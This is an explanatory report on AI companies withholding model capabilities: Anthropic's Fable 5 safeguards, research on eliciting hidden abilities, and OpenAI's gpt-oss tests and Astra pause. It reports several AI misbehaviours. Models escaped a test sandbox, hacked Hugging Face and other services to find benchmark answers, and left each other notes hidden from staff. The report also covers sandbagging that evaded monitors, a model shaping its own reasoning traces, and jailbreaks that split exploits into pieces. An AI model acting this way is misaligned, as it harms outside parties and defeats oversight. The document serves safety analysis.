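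Fable 5's safeguards were strictest in biology. Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at first, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dangerous and useful biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Mythos 5 also beat specialised protein models at predicting whether the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, a skill that could help someone design a dangerous virus.

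Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the company's higher thresholds for biological weapons or hacking, so the safeguards went beyond what those thresholds required. The company said the judgement on biology was much less clear than for earlier models.

The broad block was less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it looks, because it let the company start selling Fable sooner. Anthropic wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it made the classifier more precise. Programmers and other customers got Fable early, while the excess blocking mainly affected biologists.

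Complaints about the safeguards came quickly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable was the best model available. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defence often triggered a hand-off, including "CVE", the standard label for a publicly catalogued flaw.

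The same practitioner thought Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of about 5%. Anthropic had actually reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of all sessions, whether or not the request was harmless. That figure can hide a much higher rate for the people affected. Imagine 1,000 sessions, of which 50 involve harmless security or biology work, and suppose the safeguards trigger in 40 sessions, including 35 of those 50. The overall rate is only 4%, but 70% of the harmless security and biology sessions run into a block. (These numbers are invented.)

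Another drawback for businesses was that Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so that it could detect new attacks and reduce mistaken blocks. iTnews pointed out that paying customers could opt out of such storage with earlier models, and that regulated industries need to opt out. Anthropic later announced a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage, but the system was still not available in November.

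### How the limits changed

| Date (2026) | Change to Fable's limits |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Blocks offensive hacking, most biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation, and covertly limits work on rival AI models |
| 11 June | The covert limit becomes a visible hand-off |
| 7 August | Biology hand-offs fall by about 85%, mostly by allowing health, teaching and clinical questions |
| 1 September (5.1) | Users may search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs |
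| 9 November (5.2) | Blocks fall by about 55% overall, 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology |

The September change follows from a difference in access to code. Defenders can normally read the source code of their own software, but an attacker often has only the compiled program, the version a computer runs.

Biology hand-offs had fallen to about 9% of their June level by November, if version 5.1 left them unchanged and the August and November figures measure the same thing. Professional biologists benefited less. After the August update, Fable still handed off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for drug development. In November the classifiers still blocked most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. Researchers who need help with such tasks have to apply for access through a verification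 programme.

Anthropic's figures for mistaken blocks are harder to compare because it has used "false positive" in two senses. In August the term included very low-risk requests that fell inside a safety margin, which the classifier blocks as a precaution. In the September system card it meant only requests that the classifier was not intended to block. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives with version 5.1. But Anthropic widened the safety margin in the same release, so under the September definition, many harmless requests that the classifier still blocked would not count as false positives.

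Fewer blocks could also mean weaker protection. Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, which outsiders had attacked at length. One firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and never got it to produce a complete working exploit on its own. But in four sessions, the testers obtained one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic argues that weaker models would probably have done about as well unaided.

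### What outsiders can establish

Fable and Mythos are the clearest case so far of a withheld capability. They differ because Anthropic chose who may use which abilities. They share the same weights and price, so neither a weak model nor high running costs can explain the difference.

Some of the evidence that these abilities exist comes from outside Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but failed an industrial control simulation that Mythos Preview had sometimes finished. The institute also attacked Fable's safeguards. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak (a way past them) that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several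 steps of an attack from Fable, but couldn't reliably get a complete one. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which has access to Mythos, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of 5.1 in the company's searches for flaws.

Safety best explains the limits on hacking and biology, since Anthropic relaxes them for customers it trusts. Its motives for limiting distillation and work on rival AI models are less clear. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who lack comparable safeguards, but these limits also protect it from competitors.

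Someone without access to Mythos still has to trust Anthropic that the two versions have the same weights. If Anthropic had instead trained Fable so that it never learned to write exploits, a user who asked for one would see the same notice and get the same answer from Opus, even though the capability would be absent rather than withheld. Testing both versions on the same harmless tasks could reveal a large difference in general ability, but not a gap confined to the blocked subjects.

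Users also have to trust that there are no other covert limits. Anthropic disclosed the one it used in June, but users would have had little chance of finding it from Fable's answers alone.

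## Experiments that tell a blocked capability from a missing one

Researchers can often tell whether an ability is blocked or missing if they have deeper access to the model than Claude Fable 5's customers have. Since 2024, several groups have hidden an ability in a model, or kept it from forming, and then measured how much work it takes to bring it out.

### Four reasons a model fails a task

Suppose a model gives a useless answer to a hard question about viruses. There are four possible reasons:

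- A filter outside the model stopped the request or the answer, as Fable 5's classifiers do.
- The developer trained the model to refuse.
- The model never learned the relevant facts, because its training data did not contain them.
- The model is too weak. It may know the facts but be unable to reason through the problem or carry out a long series of steps.

A filter or a refusal means that the capability is withheld, while missing facts or weakness mean that it is absent.

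A tester can separate missing facts from lack of skill by giving the model the relevant text. To separate refusal from lack of skill, the tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Willing but Unable* (2026) used this second method on models that write code. Once the researchers had removed the refusals, a model's success depended on its size. Removing refusals brought out skills the models already had but did not create new ones.

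A model may also give worse answers than it could, without refusing, which makes it look less capable than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging.

| What the tester can use | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The ability exists and customers can reach it | All four reasons, though a notice may point to a filter |
| A version without safeguards | The ability exists, whether or not customers can reach it | Missing facts, weakness or sandbagging |
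| The weights, or permission to train the model further | The ability was already there if a few examples bring it out, but long training may have taught it | Missing facts or weakness, unless better training would have worked |

### Hiding an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. When elicitation fails, a tester may not know whether the capability is missing or hidden.

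Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden abilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform at full ability when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then trained the models further on correct answers to try to restore full ability without the password.

Training on a single worked example often restored most of the hidden performance in writing code and solving maths problems, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a page of working. Training on examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

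Results were worse when the researchers had no good examples. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left performance well short of the locked model's full ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong, often worked, but it did badly on maths because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. The lack of good examples matters most for abilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the same problem weakens a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used examples from an earlier Claude.

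The passwords may also have been unusually easy to get around. In an experiment with tiny models, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added afterwards. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but these locks were again added afterwards.

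Testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found it easier to restore a hidden ability than to tell whether one had been hidden. They examined five models, two of which other researchers had trained to underperform. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, they had judged only one of the five correctly. With permission and another 80 person-hours, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training on one correct example restored full performance in both underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that anyone had hidden an ability.

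### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Password locks hide an ability that already exists, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept one from forming by filtering the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and others on text without documents that might teach dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents, every one that contained at least two terms from a long list.

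The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. In unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The subject was still hard to train into them, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps. But the researchers acknowledge that 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training, isn't a large amount, and that other methods might recover more.

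Filtering gave no protection in an open-book test, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, so they had lacked facts, not the ability to use them. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore be more capable than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. That would restore the capability for those users without retraining the model.

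Removing individual tokens from training data may work much better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power to about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

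Slow relearning is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made a *Deep Ignorance* model relearn about as fast as its unfiltered counterpart, and made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly, without changing what either could do at the start. O'Brien and colleagues had a better reason to think the knowledge was missing, because they had removed the documents from the training data. A tester who receives a finished model from a company usually has no record of what was removed.

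Filtering training data is appealing as a form of restraint because rewording a request can't bring out facts the model never learned. But the developer has to choose what to remove before the most expensive stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. It also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, since Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking through general improvements in coding and reasoning.

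Anthropic has tried milder measures against hacking. In April 2026 it said it had experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. It also avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive hacking, according to SecurityWeek. Opus 5 was still better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributed to general gains. Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. If the rest of a model keeps improving, leaving a skill out of training apparently only slows that skill's development.

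A company's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that a capability is absent. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some filtering for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Those details matter. For its gpt-oss model, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology sources by about half. The model still did about as well at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology sources had not been cut, so halving the text on a subject evidently does far less than removing it.

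### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2. In July, a week before the planned launch, Sam Altman postponed it to run more safety tests and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He meant that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. The company released two gpt-oss models in August.

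OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained one copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking.

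In biology, the released model scored zero on a set of written questions because it refused to answer them. After further training, it passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from using a web browser, so the low score largely reflected a withheld ability. The model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

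The hacking results, by contrast, suggest a real weakness rather than a blocked capability. The model had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. It failed every simulated network attack unless the testers gave it hints. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The researchers tried several other ways to improve it, and none added more than four percentage points.

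The retrained models did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly every internal test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the biology version did about as well as o3.

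OpenAI had an interest in finding its own model safe to release, and it designed most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated the risk, because they used small training sets and simple tools and did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

### How much a failed test proves

One success proves that a model has an ability, as long as the tester didn't supply the answer and the model didn't guess it. A model that fails may still have the ability, because a different attempt might succeed.

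Suppose a model can do some task 1% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of missing the ability altogether. It takes 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

The same reasoning limits how large an ability the tester could have missed. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

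$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. The bound is much higher with fewer attempts. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten of its attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, the upper bound would have been 26%.

Whether a rare success matters depends on the consequences of failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many tries may be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own machines, but an attacker on a live system would risk discovery with each try.

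The 3/n rule accounts only for chance. A hundred tries with the same poor prompt reveal little about how a model would do with a better one. The limit on computing per attempt is another common problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit on several tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though they used only 12 problems. On hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the researchers had not found the most that any of them could do.

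More computing doesn't always raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the limit on a programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, and gained only 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens but barely improved on a set of hacking tasks when it was given many more. Scores that stay flat as the limit rises are better evidence of weakness than a single low score, although a different method might still do better. Retraining tests can also fail to recover a capability that a stronger method would recover. According to *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, stronger retraining has substantially reduced the resistance that earlier work reported.

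A failed test is worth more if the method usually finds abilities that are there. Imagine a tester who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and whose method detects 95% of such abilities. (These figures are invented.) If the method finds nothing, the probability that the ability is there falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 5\%$$

With a method that detects only 40%, the probability would fall to just 38%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate with password-locked models by counting how often a method finds an ability they hid themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural abilities may be harder to bring out, which would make the estimate too high.

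### Unseen models and unknown motives

These methods all require access to the model being tested. McFadyen and colleagues could include Mythos Preview only because Anthropic had provided it to the AI Security Institute. Their tests could not have revealed a stronger model that Anthropic had not shown to anyone.

Tests also can't establish why a company left an ability out. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks, and Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. But *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also describes the model as half the price of Fable 5, so it may simply be a smaller model, which could have the same gap without anyone intending it. Opus 5 does come close to Fable 5 in general ability, which somewhat supports Anthropic's account, because a merely weaker model would probably lag in most subjects.

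The reason for the gpt-oss delay is also uncertain. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June 2025, saying that an unexpected technical breakthrough needed more time, according to the news site ActuIA. The later tests show that OpenAI did the kind of safety work it had promised, and it would have had less reason to do so much if safety were only an excuse. The tests do not show whether the model would otherwise have been ready in July.

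## OpenAI's Astra, paused in training and released in part

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model that might be dangerously good at hacking. On 3 September it began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, but blocked its most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary customers. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview only after training it, while OpenAI also paused some training. A training pause is harder for outsiders to check than a restricted release because there is no product to test.

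OpenAI gave its account in three posts, dated 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. They cover the finding about Astra and an accident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into several companies' systems. Both led OpenAI to pause some of its work, so it takes some care to tell which danger OpenAI was responding to at each point.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* identifies these models as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and a more capable unreleased one. For the test, OpenAI had made both less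 likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the models also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, they had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found out about the break-in a week after it happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always watched its highest-risk work closely, but acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

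### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

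OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model rated High to have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The rule is stricter because a model this good at hacking could act on its own and do harm from inside the company, or someone could steal it and use it to do harm.

The rule requires safeguards, so OpenAI has to stop only the work whose safeguards aren't ready. Forlini describes it more broadly, as a commitment to pause development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

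### What OpenAI paused and what it continued

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

The second post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a wider slowdown that had begun before the finding about Astra. The third, *Path to Astra* (2026), confirmed that Astra was Critical and said which work had restarted.

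| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI stopped it right after the July incident, then let each project resume as it met the new rules |
| RL on the newest models meant for release, including some for Astra | Paused for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | On hold until 28 August |
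| Other work on Astra that broke the new security rules | Paused from 7 August, with a "significant number" of projects still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller training runs and tests, other research, and customer products | Continued |

The run that OpenAI held longest was for later models, so the hold delayed those models but probably not Astra, which OpenAI released six days after restarting the run. How far the run had got is unclear, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" it. The hold needn't have left chips idle, since OpenAI could have used them for permitted research or for customers.

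Even so, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express.

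The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the flaws were already public and Astra's training data may have included accounts of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. The scoring is also generous, because a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds.

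OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge ended in April, so it could not have memorised them. It still took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI noted that these results came from "Daybreak Blue access", the setting it gives to vetted defenders, not the version most people would get. As with Claude Fable 5, an ordinary customer who repeated the test would probably see a much lower score.

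The tests closest to the definition of Critical were on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code, then supervised it without offering any ideas. In a hardened operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack within 12 hours. In a browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

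An outside laboratory, Irregular, got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra might have done better in OpenAI's tests because OpenAI let it use up to 64 helper agents and run for more than a day.

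Irregular therefore confirmed that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but not that it met the Critical definition. OpenAI's own evidence for "many" hardened systems comes mainly from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI applied its strictest rules to Astra on evidence that a less cautious developer could have called inconclusive.

### Safeguards for misuse and for Astra acting alone

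OpenAI planned both for people using Astra to attack others and for Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers that can block an answer, both to limit misuse. It also reviews suspicious accounts, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used other AI models to write requests that would trick its earlier models into helping, so the test was bound to make those models look worse than they are in normal use. OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking model it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar tricks.

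A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough alone. If each prompt of this kind had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight of them would have about an even chance of getting through at least once:

$$1 - 0.915^8 \approx 0.51$$

OpenAI ran this test without its classifiers, which would stop some of those attempts. With all the safeguards on, four private testing firms found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new bypasses, which it says it then dealt with.

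OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unwanted actions. It reads Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions of the July incident by giving models extremely hard hacking tasks and planting an easier target they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that this zero result does not show that Astra would respect limits everywhere. Astra may also have been better at noticing tests. In simulations of ordinary coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

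The monitor's weak point is that Astra is harder to monitor than the model it replaced, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what its written reasoning should look like 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could leave signs of misbehavior out of its written reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by a design feature called "recurrent depth", which makes the model more efficient but may hasten the point at which people can no longer follow its reasoning.

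OpenAI's tests suggest that monitoring Astra's actions partly makes up for this. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was much harder to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on one set of questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such sandbagging, which makes any low score for a model like Astra harder to trust.

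### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. This expense is ongoing, but it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total spending on computing, because much of that spending goes to work that this monitoring doesn't cover.

The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI.

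OpenAI probably lost more from the delay. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and then because of extra safety work. The Critical finding can account for only part of that delay. Even if Astra had been ready to launch on 7 August, the finding held it back by less than four weeks.

### Who can use Astra's hacking abilities

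OpenAI first released Astra to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" hours after the launch. A delay this short could reflect either caution or limited capacity.

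The lasting restriction is on what customers can do with Astra. The public version can review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

OpenAI introduced its Daybreak programme in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 10 August, three days after slowing Astra, it divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser limits. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts, sign legal statements and accept monitoring.

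The share of cyber requests that Astra completes depends heavily on the user's access tier. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For mock attacks that test a company's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. Shivam reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95% of such requests. OpenAI introduced that model, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after saying it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

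At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI declined to name them. The company said it would give access to more Daybreak Blue users once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration".

On 5 November OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it said beat Astra at most hacking tasks even when Astra didn't refuse. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the new model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. On 17 November OpenAI released an updated general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this time paying ChatGPT users and developers got access on the first day.

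Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI had admitted in September that Astra's limits would interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. It has since opened Daybreak to thousands of security professionals, many more than could use Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing began. The complaint remains reasonable for anyone still waiting for approval.

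### Did OpenAI act too late?

Critics can fairly point out that OpenAI slowed down only after its models had hacked five outside services. Its own rules would not have prevented the accident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and its framework requires a High model to have safeguards by the time it is released, but not during internal tests.

OpenAI replied that its normal safeguards would probably have prevented the incident. That isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI had switched them off as part of the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The changes it made afterwards are a better answer. It now monitors all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't show within another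 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework, which comes close to conceding the critics' point.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September post, it said that the two-week pause began with the incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The pause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds to an accident than of how it applies the Critical threshold.

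Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff did not notice immediately. The report is unconfirmed, and OpenAI did not mention this in its three posts. If the report is true, OpenAI had more direct evidence of danger from Astra than the model's test scores, and left it out of its public explanation.

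### How much OpenAI could decide for itself

Nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability, so the phrase "cannot rule out" leaves OpenAI to decide how much doubt triggers the stricter rules. The definition of Critical doesn't settle this, because it gives no number for "many" systems and no standard for "hardened".

OpenAI used this freedom cautiously with Astra's hacking ability, acting on a few days of tests and confirming the result more than three weeks later. It was less cautious in biology, where it concluded that Astra was not Critical because the model scored below provisional thresholds on four tests. OpenAI described three of those thresholds as difficult to set and based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also warned that its tests show only the minimum a model can do. The biology scores were mostly well short of the thresholds, so the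 conclusion may be right. But a low score on an uncertain test doesn't rule out much, and OpenAI could have applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to biology.

OpenAI also judged its own compliance. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the full report on Astra's safeguards is internal. OpenAI defends itself by saying that outsiders were involved too. Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities, the nonprofit SecureBio tested its abilities in biology, and the AI Security Institute examined how easy it was to monitor. Altman told reporters that Astra had also gone through a voluntary White House review, and that officials had not asked for changes to the safeguards.

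Outsiders can learn a good deal about the model from these checks, but much less about whether OpenAI followed its rules. The AI Security Institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, where monitoring matters most. OpenAI did not report giving any of these groups the power to stop the release, and none of them publicly confirmed that the largest training run was on hold until 28 August.

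### Which parts were restraint

The blocked hacking abilities and the delayed training run need separate answers to the report's four questions.

| Question | Hacking abilities blocked in the public Astra | The RL run on hold until 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Does the capability exist? | Yes, though outsiders have not confirmed that it is Critical | Not at the time, since OpenAI had put off the training |
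| Who is denied it? | Customers outside Daybreak, and Blue users for the most advanced requests | Everyone, including OpenAI |
| Would OpenAI have gone ahead otherwise? | Very probably | Very probably, some weeks earlier |
| Was safety the deciding reason? | Very probably | Probably, on OpenAI's word |

The evidence of restraint is strongest for the blocked abilities. OpenAI had a finished model and willing buyers, and it unlocked more of the model's abilities for customers it had vetted. A shortage of chips would not explain why a bank's security team can get an exploit from Astra and an anonymous subscriber can't. OpenAI earns some revenue from selling security tools to vetted customers, but it could have sold the same abilities to everyone.

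The pauses in training are harder to judge. The two-week pause shows little about how much OpenAI worries about future models, because any company whose models had just broken into five outside services would have needed to repair its security, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. Keeping the largest run on hold afterwards is better evidence of such worry, because OpenAI had already resumed smaller runs and its competitors were under no obligation to wait. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause. But the hold lasted only weeks, and OpenAI has not published records showing when the run would otherwise have started.

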